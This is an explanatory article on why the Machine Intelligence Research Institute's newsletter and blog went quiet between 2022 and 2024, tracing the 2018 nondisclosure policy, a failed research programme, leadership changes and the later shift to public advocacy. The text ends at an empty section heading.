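# The gaps in MIRI's newsletter and blog, 2020 to 2024

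## What were MIRI's newsletter and blog, and what did the 2018 nondisclosure policy cover?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California. Its stated mission is to address "the most serious hazards posed by smarter-than-human artificial intelligence". Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and they first planned to build a friendly, self-improving AI themselves, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It took its present name in January 2013. MIRI has become much more pessimistic since its founding. In *The Problem* (2024), it gives its research scientists' view that smarter-than-human AI will bring "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops it this decade. Nate Soares became executive director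 in 2015 and was president by October 2026, according to Gioino (2026), *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

For years MIRI told the public about its work through a blog and an emailed newsletter. In November 2018 it decided to keep most of its research results private. The newsletter stopped after July 2022 and came back in April 2024. To judge whether that gap was part of the same secrecy, we first need to know what the newsletter was for and what the 2018 policy covered.

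### The newsletter and the blog

MIRI started its blog in 2007. In July 2012 it also began sending out a monthly newsletter and posting each issue on the blog, according to Timelines. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), then the executive director, opened the first issue by promising "the latest updates" and asking for money. He and Louie Helm, the director of development, wrote most of the rest for people who might give money or time. This part covered a fundraising drive with a target of $300,000, a profile of a donor (one was to follow every month), and ways to volunteer, intern or apply for a job. They also included a more substantial account of the institute's progress on the strategic plan it had published in August 2011, with references to the plan's numbered sections, so donors could use the newsletter to check on strategy as well as news. The issue ended with a list of links to robot news.

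Its readership was modest and loyal. MIRI's *2013 in Review* lists 9,152 subscribers in January 2013 and 10,024 that December. MIRI deliberately reduced its outreach that year, and the review describes its social media posts as worthwhile mainly for keeping existing supporters in touch.

In February 2015, at readers' request, MIRI (2015) set up a second mailing list for technical papers only, so researchers could follow this work without reading the newsletter. Each email covered one paper and gave its title, authors, abstract and a link.

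The newsletter changed hands that summer. In *June 2015 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2015) said goodbye before moving to the charity evaluator GiveWell, and named Soares as his successor. In *July 2015 Newsletter*, Rob Bensinger (2015), whose name is on much of what MIRI published in the following years, introduced himself as MIRI's outreach coordinator and said he would keep readers up to date on MIRI's activities and relevant news. His first issue, sent on 5 July 2015, is typical, with research updates followed by general updates and then links. The general updates include a job advertisement for an office manager, a three-year grant of $250,000 from the Future of Life Institute, the news that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had become a research advisor, and a pointer to answers Soares had given about MIRI's strategy on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.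 The issue had something for donors, possible recruits and researchers at other institutes. In January 2021 MIRI still offered the newsletter on its homepage as "latest news and updates", next to the invitations to join the team and to donate.

### The policy of November 2018

On 22 November 2018 MIRI published *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, a very long post under Soares's name. Several of his colleagues wrote parts of it, and he said his byline meant he endorsed all of it. The post described two bodies of research.

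The older research, agent foundations, dates from a 2014 agenda and studies mathematically how idealised agents reason and decide. By 2018 it centred on what MIRI calls embedded agency, which concerns agents that have no sharp boundary with their environment, are smaller than it, must reason about themselves, and may contain parts that work against each other. The newer research began in 2017. MIRI's staff wrote software, much of it in Haskell, to test their intuitions, and they hoped, among other things, to find a new basis for optimisation that would be easier to understand than the gradient descent behind modern machine learning. Soares said that MIRI would not distribute the technical details of these newer directions any time soon. In 2020 MIRI concluded that they had largely failed.

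The two shared an aim that Soares called deconfusion. To be deconfused about a topic is to be able to think about it "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. A ten-year-old, or the best mathematician of 1700, asks how eight plus infinity can still be infinity and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. A student today does not get stuck there, because Georg Cantor and others worked out better concepts and passed them on. MIRI's favourite case from its own work was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Soares valued it because a few years earlier no one at MIRI could have written down any theory of how to do this, though he did not think machine learning engineers would ever use it.

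The post also compares MIRI's research to the early study of electromagnetism. Michael Faraday understood a great deal about the subject but could express it only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read those pages and condensed them into three lines. Soares thought most of MIRI's research at the time was at best at the Faraday stage, and he saw little reason to press it on anyone before it reached the Maxwell stage. The comparison is weakened by the post's own account, in which Maxwell reached his equations by reading Faraday's work without belonging to a closed research group with him.

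Under the 2018 policy, MIRI's research was to be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that "most results discovered within MIRI will remain internal-only" unless there was "an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually base that decision on "a specific anticipated safety upside". Before 2018, the default had been to publish.

Soares gave five reasons for the policy. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of human extinction. Half-formed ideas would be of little use to outsiders. Writing them up and defending them to a wide audience took time from finding new ones. Insights about alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend) might also help people build more powerful AI. And researchers thought more freely when they could share an idea with colleagues first and work out later whether it was safe to publish. Only the last two reasons concern the danger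 of publishing. The first three are about how a small staff should spend its time, and would apply even if its results were harmless.

Soares made his most careful argument about the worry over capabilities, using two pieces of mathematics. The first is interval arithmetic. An ordinary square-root function takes one number and returns one number, with a small rounding error. The interval version takes lower and upper bounds and returns lower and upper bounds, so if the input is between 4 and 9, the output is between 2 and 3. Developing this version takes careful thought about errors and provides a guarantee that the ordinary one lacks, but it doesn't make any computation faster. If insights into alignment are like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as it can.

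Probability theory is the other case. On its own it is not enough to distinguish a picture of a cat from other pictures, and an engineer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. Yet people discovered machine learning largely through probability and statistics. Someone who had worried in advance about where the theory might lead would have been right, but could not have known it. If insights into alignment are like this, it is much less clear that publishing them does good. Soares argued that nobody can tell early on which kind of insight MIRI will find, and concluded that MIRI should be slow to release its results, with "potentially very long delays".

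Soares conceded that this argument would be weaker if existing methods were already close to producing human-level AI, because MIRI's ideas would then hardly have time to influence anyone's capabilities research. Someone unsure of the timing can accept both this argument and the appeal to haste, though the two are in slight tension. Soares wrote that MIRI's staff disagreed about the timing and that he did not want a policy that was safe only if time was short.

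Soares offered some evidence for the claim about freer thinking. MIRI had set up closed retreats and rooms where everyone understood that nothing said would be shared outside, except perhaps after "some lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process". Researchers reported that they flinched less from new ideas there and brainstormed more widely. These were the impressions of people who already liked the arrangement, including Soares, and he gave no measure of whether it led to better research.

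Soares acknowledged that the policy had drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers. It would do less to speed up the work of researchers elsewhere and would get less scientific feedback from them. Donors would have less information for deciding whether the work deserved support, and keeping secrets would take social and logistical effort. Soares expected MIRI to offset some of the damage to recruitment and was not very worried about the effect on outside researchers' progress, but he thought MIRI would have to accept the other drawbacks in full. These drawbacks were the reason MIRI had not adopted such a policy years earlier, when it had less money and few others were making the public case for AI safety.

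MIRI's figures from the next year or so do not show a collapse. Its review of 2018 reported just over $5.1 million in donations from 637 contributors. These figures were 12% and 16% lower than in 2017, but the policy became public only in the last weeks of 2018, and a cryptocurrency boom had raised the 2017 total. By December 2019, MIRI had added eight research staff in two years, with a ninth about to start, against a goal of around ten (MIRI, 2019). Damage to collaboration and feedback would be harder to see in such figures.

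The first outside reactions came on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many of MIRI's readers gathered. Bensinger (2018) linked to the post there on the day it appeared, in *On MIRI's new research directions*, and the replies were mostly sympathetic. Ben Pace, one of the people who run the forum, thought the decision sensible for a group that wanted only to make research progress, but "a very bad strategy from the perspective of outreach" and of building up the field. Davidmanheim recognised the difficulty from biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent an attack in case they give someone the idea, and where keeping what you think separate from what you say has a real downside.

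Two commenters pointed to people the policy would disadvantage. Donald Hobson gave the example of a bright newcomer who might join MIRI in five years and was reading its papers to get familiar with the area. Hobson argued that even rough scraps would be worth posting for such readers, once MIRI was confident that they were safe. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on limiting what AI agents do, did not look forward to spending it rediscovering things MIRI already knew, but still thought the policy might be right. Nobody in the thread asked whether MIRI would keep reporting on itself.

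### Research results, news and strategy

The policy's wording covers research results, and the post that announced it contains thousands of words of strategy. Soares said there that although the technical details would stay private, MIRI had "a good deal to say about this research on the meta level". Four days later the newsletter went out as usual. In it MIRI (2018) reported the new policy, opened the annual fundraiser, invited applications for a series of workshops, and linked to new alignment posts, including the full *Embedded Agency* series by its researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. In the fundraiser post, MIRI told donors that it had hired two of the ten new researchers it wanted by the end of 2019 and explained why its budget was uncertain. A year later MIRI published a projected budget of $6.8 million for 2020 and an admission from Soares that progress had been slower than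 he expected.

However, keeping results private also limited what MIRI could report about its progress. At the start of 2018, Garrabrant published predictions of how much progress MIRI would make in each of five areas of agent foundations. When MIRI scored them, the published work fell short in three areas and matched the prediction in two. But more of the year's research had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected, so the scores were a poor guide to overall progress. MIRI dropped the exercise for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose. Donors lost one of their few ways to judge MIRI's progress, even though MIRI had not decided to tell them less. The December 2019 progress report was similarly limited. Soares wrote of noticing that order theory was the right tool for three seemingly unrelated problems, but did not say which problems and granted that the description was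 "extremely abstract".

A footnote to the 2018 post bears more directly on the newsletter and the blog. Soares wrote that he and MIRI's other senior staff had never been very good at explaining what they were doing and why, so readers might not notice a great change. "It's new, however, for us to not be making it a priority", he added, referring to the attempt to explain where they were coming from. The post also says that MIRI had been encouraging its researchers to worry less about appealing to a wide audience, even in their public work. Soares ended by saying that "we're focusing on research and not exposition now" applied to him too, and that he needed to get back to work. These statements made explanation a lower priority but didn't forbid publishing, so an institute acting on them could say less about its plans without deciding to hide them.

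## When did the newsletter and blog stop, and when did they come back?

MIRI sent its newsletter about once a month through the February 2022 issue. It then published one issue on 30 July 2022 and no more until 12 April 2024. The blog stopped for a much shorter time, from 30 July 2022 to about the start of February 2023.

MIRI kept sending its newsletter nearly every month for more than three years after it adopted its nondisclosure policy in November 2018. The newsletter's schedule therefore doesn't suggest that MIRI's public communication was already declining gradually in 2019.

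### The count, year by year

MIRI appears to have sent a newsletter every month in 2018, 2019 and 2020. Its blog has a newsletter category that lists issues newest first, six to a page. The category shows one issue for each month from January to June 2019 and from July to December 2020. The two pages between those groups have room for twelve issues, matching the twelve months in between. Similarly, three pages, with room for eighteen issues, lie between the October 2017 and May 2019 issues, which are separated by eighteen months. This method would miss a skipped month if MIRI had sent two issues in another month.

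The evidence for 2021 is slightly less complete, with issues found for nine of the twelve months. Bensinger posted one for each month from July to November, and MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) followed on 31 December. The other three are for January, February and June. No issues were found for March, April or May, and the table below counts them only because the newsletter was monthly before and after that gap.

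MIRI's issue numbers give a rough check on how many months it skipped. MIRI (2025) put the number 121 in the title of its February 2025 newsletter. If MIRI had sent an issue every month from July 2012 to February 2022, one in July 2022 and five in 2024, the February 2025 issue would have been number 123. So if MIRI counted from the first issue, it skipped only about two months in almost ten years, and it can't have skipped all three of the doubtful months in 2021 unless it sent an extra issue at some other time.

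The table lists each newsletter issue under the month in its title, even when MIRI posted it a day or two into the next month. It gives examples of other blog posts instead of a total, because the record of those posts is too incomplete to count them reliably.

| Year | Newsletter issues | Examples of other blog posts | Statements of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 | Annual fundraiser | November: new research directions and the nondisclosure policy |
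| 2019 | 12 | Annual fundraiser, progress report | None |
| 2020 | 12 | None by Bensinger from June to November | December: review of the year and plans |
| 2021 | 12 (9 confirmed) | Transcripts of debates about AI risk | None |
| 2022 | 3 | The last of those transcripts | None on the blog |
| 2023 | 0 | Podcast transcript, new leadership, US Senate forum | None |
| 2024 | 5 | End-of-year update | January: mission and strategy; May: communications strategy |
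| 2025 | 4 | Fundraiser, job advertisement, essays by individual staff | December: plans for 2026, in the fundraiser post |
| 2026 | 2, probably 3 | Policy memos, summaries of reports | None |

The table gives some support to the idea of an earlier decline. Bensinger posted only newsletters on the blog from June to November 2020, and did the same in roughly the same months of 2021. Other staff could post too, but keeping readers up to date was Bensinger's job. A visitor who skipped the newsletters might well have thought the blog was in decline.

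MIRI's annual fundraiser also stopped after 2019. In November 2020 Bensinger told readers that MIRI would not run a formal one that year after all, and he said the same in November 2021. Supporters could still give, and MIRI reported early in 2021 that donations and matching funds from Giving Tuesday, a day of charitable giving, totaled $207,436. But MIRI now had less need to use the newsletter to appeal to donors.

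The newsletters of these years still contained news about research. In the autumn of 2020 they covered Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames*, a new mathematical framework for agency. In 2021 Bensinger described Garrabrant's finite factored sets, a way of reasoning about which events come before which, as "one of MIRI's largest results to date". Both belong to the older, public side of MIRI's research. The December 2020 issue opened with news that progress on the private side had been disappointing.

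### Two gaps of different lengths

The newsletter stopped coming out monthly in the spring of 2022. MIRI had sent issues for December 2021 and January 2022. The January issue has no date, but its post number on the blog falls between December's and February's. MIRI posted the February issue on 1 March and the next one 151 days later, on 30 July. Between those dates, Bensinger posted only three transcripts on the blog.

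The hiatus itself lasted 622 days, a little over twenty months. When the newsletter returned, its new writer said the pause had begun in July 2022. Subscribers could have noticed a slowdown before then, since they received only one newsletter in the 773 days from 1 March 2022 to 12 April 2024.

The blog started again around the beginning of February 2023, about six months after the July 2022 newsletter and fourteen months before the next newsletter. Bensinger's first post after the gap was a transcript of Yudkowsky's interview on *Bankless*, a cryptocurrency show. The interview went out on 20 February 2023, and Bensinger posted the transcript about two weeks later. In October MIRI announced a change of leadership. On 6 December Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, took part in a US Senate forum on the risks of AI and wrote about it on the blog the same day.

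The newsletter and the blog were both inactive for only about six months, but the blog had few posts after it resumed. MIRI's listing shows none between the strategy update of January 2024 and the newsletter of 12 April. This three-month gap came just after MIRI had declared public communication one of its main priorities, so it is very unlikely to have been an attempt to keep quiet.

### What MIRI published around the gap

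Shortly before the newsletter faltered, MIRI published a great deal about its thinking. In November 2021, it released an edited chat from early September between Yudkowsky and invited guests, most of them anonymous. They discussed what anyone could do to prevent a disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. A much longer series of debates followed.

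These were the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a set of largely unedited chat logs in which Yudkowsky and Soares argued with researchers from other organisations. The participants included Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Richard Ngo, who by then worked at OpenAI. MIRI had released eight logs by the end of December. In the first, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether people could build a powerful AI that does not choose its actions by working out which ones would best achieve some outcome. Yudkowsky thought this would be very hard to do. In later logs about the speed of progress, Christiano expected AI's abilities to rise more gradually and predictably than Yudkowsky, who expected sudden jumps. The two then worked out the terms of a bet on whether AI would solve problems from the International Mathematical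 Olympiad.

The debates were about strategy and forecasting, and MIRI let its critics answer at length. In its February 2022 newsletter, MIRI invited readers to put questions to the participants on LessWrong that Wednesday. This suggests that MIRI was not trying to hide its view of the situation. It is unclear from the logs whether it was equally open about what it planned to do next.

The blog had also begun to carry second copies of material already posted on the forums. MIRI told readers in the newsletter posted on 1 March that the last logs were already out, but three of those logs appear on the blog after that newsletter. Readers who followed the discussion on the forums therefore saw them first.

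The forums mattered even more over the next few months. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on LessWrong. Despite its joking title and date, the post seriously explained why he thought humanity would probably not survive and how people who agreed should act. The newsletter didn't link to it until the end of July.

That link appeared in the last issue before the hiatus, *July 2022 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2022), which led with three long pieces. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect AGI to cause a catastrophe and to think that existing research, including MIRI's, was failing to prevent one. He would accept an AGI that completed some decisive and very difficult engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought researchers were not on course to achieve even this.

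The second piece was Soares's essay on the "sharp left turn". He predicted that at some point an AI's abilities would start to carry over well to many new situations, while the training meant to keep it safe would not. Constraints that had held while the system was weaker would then fail. He thought very little research addressed this problem. In the third piece, Yudkowsky described six things an AGI project would need to have a realistic chance of avoiding disaster. They include trustworthy leadership, enough resources and strong security. Another is "research closure", the ability to keep results inside the project, so the piece also publicly explained why MIRI believed in keeping research secret.

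Bensinger was open about MIRI's position in the rest of the issue too. He said he knew of no one at MIRI whose estimate of the time left before AGI had shortened that year, since Yudkowsky and Soares already expected it fairly soon. He also stressed that MIRI's leaders thought humanity would lose nearly all of the future's value if it never built AGI. This openness would be strange in the last issue before the gap if MIRI had stopped the newsletter to avoid talking about strategy.

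*2022 MIRI Alignment Discussion* (2022), a LessWrong collection of MIRI's writing from that year, includes at least five pieces that the newsletter's July issue does not mention. One explains how various research plans miss the hard parts of alignment, and another argues that disaster could come about in many different ways.

In 2023, while the newsletter was still suspended, MIRI reached a far larger audience than it ever had by email. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky responded in *TIME* that six months was not enough and that the world needed an indefinite moratorium. According to Stewart, the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. Yudkowsky then gave a TED talk, and he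 and Soares appeared on several podcasts. Soares also wrote essays on AI risk and comments on an OpenAI strategy document.

The public could easily find most of this, but donors who relied on the newsletter would not have received it in one place. They also would have learned little from it about the institute itself, such as which projects were going well, because interviews about human extinction seldom cover that.

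### The return

The newsletter returned on 12 April 2024 with an issue by Harlan Stewart, who wrote that it was "back in action after a hiatus since July 2022". Stewart had recently joined MIRI's communications team and would run the newsletter with Bensinger. He summarised the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which had put policy and communications ahead of research, and listed the main essays and media appearances since 2022. He also promised an issue the following month and pointed readers to a new page that would collect MIRI's writing and appearances.

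In the May issue, MIRI (2024) summarized outside events that the newsletter had missed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden signed an executive order on AI, the United Kingdom held an international summit on AI safety, and the European Union passed its AI Act. For most of the newsletter's life, few people outside a small community had taken an interest in its subject, and that changed while the newsletter was not being published.

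In the May issue, MIRI also closed a project it had begun before the hiatus. In November 2021 it had offered $200,000 for a set of stories annotated with the thoughts behind them, and another $1 million to make the set ten times larger. It hoped that training models on these stories would reveal more of their inner workings, and that the money would attract someone able to run the project without much supervision. Neither happened, and by 2024 machine learning had changed since the project began. Stewart also wrote in the issue that some AI companies appeared to be breaking promises they had made at the British summit. On 15 May he added a correction saying he was now highly uncertain whether they had made specific promises at all.

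The monthly schedule lasted for three issues. After the June issue, MIRI published one in September and another after the Nobel Prize in Physics on 8 October. The latter opened with Geoffrey Hinton's award. MIRI had planned a December issue, but the listing has only an end-of-year update and a staff member's essay between the autumn newsletter and issue 121 on 6 February 2025. The December issue seems to have been delayed until the new year.

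People who followed MIRI through forums may have seen even less. The Alignment Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)*, a running log of posts about the institute, includes the April, May and June 2024 issues but neither of the later two. To anyone relying on that log, the newsletter would have seemed to come back and stop again within three months. On LessWrong, commenters on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) discussed whether agent foundations research could continue elsewhere. One said that a network set up on behalf of several former MIRI researchers had received only small amounts of funding.

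MIRI published four issues in 2025, numbered 121 to 124. They came out between 6 February and 2 December, about a hundred days apart on average, and reflected MIRI's new priorities. Issue 121 had a good deal about MIRI's technical governance team, which studies how governments could regulate AI and check that other countries are keeping to an agreement. In issue 124, MIRI (2025) opened its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. Stewart had said in April 2024 that MIRI might hold one at the end of that year, so this too came later than first suggested.

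The blog then paused again for 97 days, about half the length of the gap in 2022 and 2023. Longterm Wiki's *MIRI Blog (Machine Intelligence Research Institute)*, a copy of the blog's front page from 20 March 2026, has no posts between 11 December 2025 and 18 March 2026. Yet MIRI was expanding quickly at the time. In its fundraiser post, MIRI (2025) said its communications team had roughly seven people, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and that it planned to hire more. By March the team had grown from five to thirteen. A gap in the blog is therefore weak evidence that MIRI is withdrawing from public view, or even that it has little to report.

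In issue 125, on 19 March 2026, MIRI (2026) said that the newsletter would continue "on a quarterly basis", roughly its pace in 2025. Alana Horowitz Friedman, one of the new staff, wrote the issue with Bensinger. They used much of it to ask readers to buy tickets for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI in which Yudkowsky appears.

Issue 126 came out on schedule on 30 June. In it, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a separate channel with daily news and commentary and a podcast version. StopWatch covers jobs, privacy and other subjects as well as extinction, in the hope of interesting a wider audience in MIRI's main concern. The blog's most recent newsletter is probably *Meeting the moment*, posted in autumn 2026. The blog lists it without an issue number, but it opens like a newsletter, with the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI company Anthropic and the calls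 for a slowdown that followed.

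## What reasons did MIRI give for saying less, and later for saying more?

MIRI appears never to have said why its newsletter stopped in 2022. Its leaders did explain why they had no strategy to announce after 2020, why they had stopped holding fundraisers, and why they began speaking to the general public in 2023. These explanations account for much of the silence, but most of them came late.

### December 2020: a failed project and no replacement

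On 21 December 2020, MIRI (2020) published a review of the year by Malo Bourgon, then its chief operating officer. It includes a statement by Soares about the mostly private research that MIRI had begun in 2017. He had been most excited about a search for new foundations for AI that people could align in practice, without relying on gradient descent. "That project has, at this point, largely failed", he wrote, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

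Soares didn't know why the project had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might be very hard, or the theory behind it might be wrong. He gave up partly because the work was going too slowly, though he still had some hope in the theory. In his view, alignment research has to succeed before someone builds AGI, so a slow project may be worth dropping even if its ideas are sound. Some of the staff kept trying to rescue the project, and others moved to different experiments. Some left MIRI, which was turning away from the work that suited them best.

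After this failure, MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most of the proposals in the field, and Bourgon warned that whatever MIRI did next would probably not resemble what was popular elsewhere. He said MIRI might house a variety of research projects, commit to one new approach if it found a good enough one, or carry insights from the 2017 work into something else. In the meantime, Soares said, MIRI was "regrouping". Bourgon promised more news about strategy "as our plans solidify".

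MIRI's stated reason for saying less about its strategy was therefore that it didn't have one. The promise had no date, and anyone who took it literally would have expected to hear nothing until MIRI settled on a plan. Bourgon didn't say why MIRI would wait instead of occasionally reporting on its search, which it could have done without revealing private results.

Bourgon also gave no technical account of what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could not judge the failure or learn from it. He probably left it out because the nondisclosure policy still covered most of MIRI's research. He described some public work, including infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses you are considering. But he cautioned that the public work was not representative of MIRI's research as a whole.

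MIRI gave newsletter subscribers a milder version, telling them that it had made less concrete progress than expected and was "scaling back" the work. The newsletter linked to Bourgon's review but left out the words "largely failed" and the news that staff were leaving.

Bourgon was more precise about money. He estimated that MIRI had spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, above the range he had forecast, mostly because of the cost of moving staff and taking precautions during the pandemic. Open Philanthropy had given $4.38 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $903,000, and other donors about $1.1 million, for a total of roughly $6.4 million. He expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021.

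MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, partly because this support was strong and partly because its research was in transition. Bourgon wrote that "we'll wait to make our case to donors when our plans are more solid". MIRI thus postponed both its next strategy update and its next appeal to donors until then. Skipping the annual fundraiser also removed a regular occasion for MIRI to explain what it was doing.

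### The move that didn't happen

Bourgon's review also said that MIRI might leave Berkeley. Many of its researchers had spent the pandemic living and working together in fairly rural places, and found they worked better there. MIRI had already been considering a move for years because of the Bay Area's housing crisis and doubts about the local culture. In a LessWrong discussion, *The Rationalist Community's Location Problem*, an employee said that MIRI was seriously considering moving to another country, most likely Canada, or to another part of the United States.

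In May 2021 MIRI asked LessWrong readers for advice on where to move, in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion*. By then a move was highly probable, and MIRI hoped to choose a place within about six weeks. Its staff had spent hundreds of hours on the search. They wanted a property of at least 20 acres, quiet enough for long walks and close enough to a town for restaurants and taxis. Their two favourites were near Bellingham in Washington State and Peekskill in New York. Their questions to readers covered topics such as the local culture and how well tall rubber boots keep off ticks.

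On 28 June Blake Borgeson, the board member who had led the search, announced that MIRI would stay. Bellingham now seemed too isolated and too dark in winter, and the area around Peekskill had a lot of Lyme disease. But his main reason was that MIRI had become less certain of its plans since the December review, and didn't want to pay a large cost up front based on a guess about what it would look like in two or five years.

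This is good evidence that the uncertainty was real. Six months after MIRI said it had no settled plan, it cancelled a move it had put a lot of effort into because it still didn't have one. The episode also shows that MIRI was willing to discuss its own affairs in public, in more detail than most employers would. It did so on a forum, though, and gave no hint of which research plans it was considering. The search for a plan went on for at least another year. When someone asked in 2022 about MIRI's plan for solving alignment, a staff member replied that it didn't currently have one.

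### October 2023: new leaders and low morale

In October 2023 MIRI (2023) announced that Bourgon had taken over from Soares as its chief executive. Bourgon had begun the job on trial in February and officially in June, so the news was about four months late. Gretta Duleba, the new communications manager, wrote the announcement and called it "somewhat overdue". She didn't directly explain the delay, but she wrote that MIRI had much more to say about its strategy and that she didn't want this to "further delay" the news about staff. MIRI had probably been trying to announce both together.

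A reader asked for MIRI's most important messages to the public and policymakers. Duleba replied that a proper answer might take a while because MIRI was still working out its messaging. MIRI had long had this difficulty. In 2022 it released a 2017 draft on what an AGI project would need, after staff had repeatedly failed to rewrite it to their own satisfaction.

Soares wrote that handing over to Bourgon mostly made official what was already happening, since Bourgon had run MIRI from day to day for many years. He added that "morale has been low" in recent years and that he, at least, hadn't seen many hopeful paths. Growing public concern about AI had since opened some new ones, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use them.

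One commenter found it odd to defend the status quo while reporting low morale. Bourgon replied that most people at MIRI had come to think the world's situation was getting worse, and that Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research they had been most optimistic about and hadn't found anything to replace it. They also showed their despair openly, which was hard on a small organisation because they were its chief executive and founder. Bourgon hoped to do better at rallying the staff.

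Neither man connected low morale with the newsletter, and Soares and Yudkowsky wrote a great many essays in 2022 despite it. At most, low morale might explain why MIRI neglected the monthly digest and other news about itself while it was writing so much about the fate of the world.

According to the announcement, Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was most promising, and the board had given each of them a separate budget to fund what he preferred. This may be another reason MIRI said less, because an institute that divides its research money this way can't easily publish a single account of its research strategy.

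### The fear of making AI sound exciting

The comments on the announcement include the nearest thing to an admission that MIRI had deliberately kept quiet. One reader was surprised that MIRI now wanted people to talk about AI risk with their friends and families. The reader had declined to help with a popular book on AI safety because they assumed that wide public awareness of superintelligence would speed up its development.

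Duleba replied that a version of this had been "a prevailing view at MIRI for a long time, I'm told". People feared that talking about how powerful AI could become would only excite others and make them go faster. Many at MIRI now believed that AI had attracted so much energy and attention that silence could no longer help, so it was better to speak openly about the risks.

Her comment is second-hand, because she had worked at MIRI full-time only since September and said the attitude was older than her time there. No colleague who had been there longer confirmed or corrected it in the exchange. She had also just given more ordinary reasons why people who worried about AI hadn't raised it with outsiders: they expected to be dismissed or misunderstood, thought it would be fruitless, or didn't want to frighten anyone.

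Even if Duleba was right about the older view, it doesn't explain the pause well. A newsletter about hiring and new papers, sent to people who had asked for it, was unlikely to set off a race to build AI. Just before the pause, MIRI had also published *AGI Ruin*, which is about how powerful and deadly AGI would be. The older view better explains why MIRI had for years aimed its outreach at technical people rather than the public.

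The nondisclosure policy also came up in the comments. A staff member conceded that MIRI had not been very good at communicating its research, partly because "we were/are keeping our work secret on purpose" and partly because communicating is hard. The word "are" suggests that some of this secrecy continued in late 2023, when MIRI was already giving as many interviews as it could.

### January 2024: why MIRI decided to speak up

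MIRI published the promised strategy update on its blog in January 2024, just over three years after the previous one. Bourgon wrote that MIRI had spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting its older research on a smaller scale, talking with others who worked on AI risk, and writing up its background views. It had also helped set up a shared office for other AI safety organisations, such as Redwood Research. He didn't say which plans MIRI had examined and rejected, or why it hadn't told people about any of this earlier.

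He explained the new strategy much more fully. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood far better how to make it safe. Until recently, it had put more hope in a technical solution, despite very slow progress, because the difficulties of such an agreement were so obvious. It changed its mind because it became still more pessimistic about finding a technical solution in time, and because its first attempts to speak to the public went better than it expected.

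The pessimism came partly from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. Some of them now found it more plausible that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new ideas. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

The hope came from the public's reaction. Bourgon wrote that many people without a technical background had responded sensibly to Yudkowsky's *Bankless* interview and his article in *TIME*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both leading AI researchers, had spoken publicly about the danger. At the Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

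None of this is strong evidence that governments would agree to a halt, and Bourgon didn't claim it was. He described MIRI's communications as a "moderate success" and thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity. He favored policy work because every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. The change therefore depended as much on MIRI's despair about research as on the welcome it got from the public.

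The change was also gradual, and MIRI began to speak more openly before it had a strategy that required it to. According to a staff comment on the October announcement, by the end of 2022 MIRI had joined the calls to stop building AGI, mostly on principle and "for lack of any better ideas". It became optimistic about policy mainly in 2023.

Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's new research manager, disagreed with the order of priorities, and MIRI printed her dissent in a footnote. She accepted that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term, but thought that MIRI's real advantage over a longer period was in research, and she wanted it to hire more people for experimental work. She argued that government science advisers, regulators and the AI companies' decision makers needed technical arguments, ideally with experimental support, more than the public needed philosophical ones. She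 also expected that a scientific consensus on the risks would achieve more in the next one to three years than hoping for substantial regulation would.

In May 2024, Duleba's *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024) set out how MIRI would communicate. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic. She declined because many other groups were already doing that, she thought audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and she believed a watered-down message could never win the drastic measures MIRI wanted. This was a sharp change from the 2018 policy update, in which Soares wrote that explaining itself was no longer a priority for MIRI.

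### The newsletter returns without an explanation

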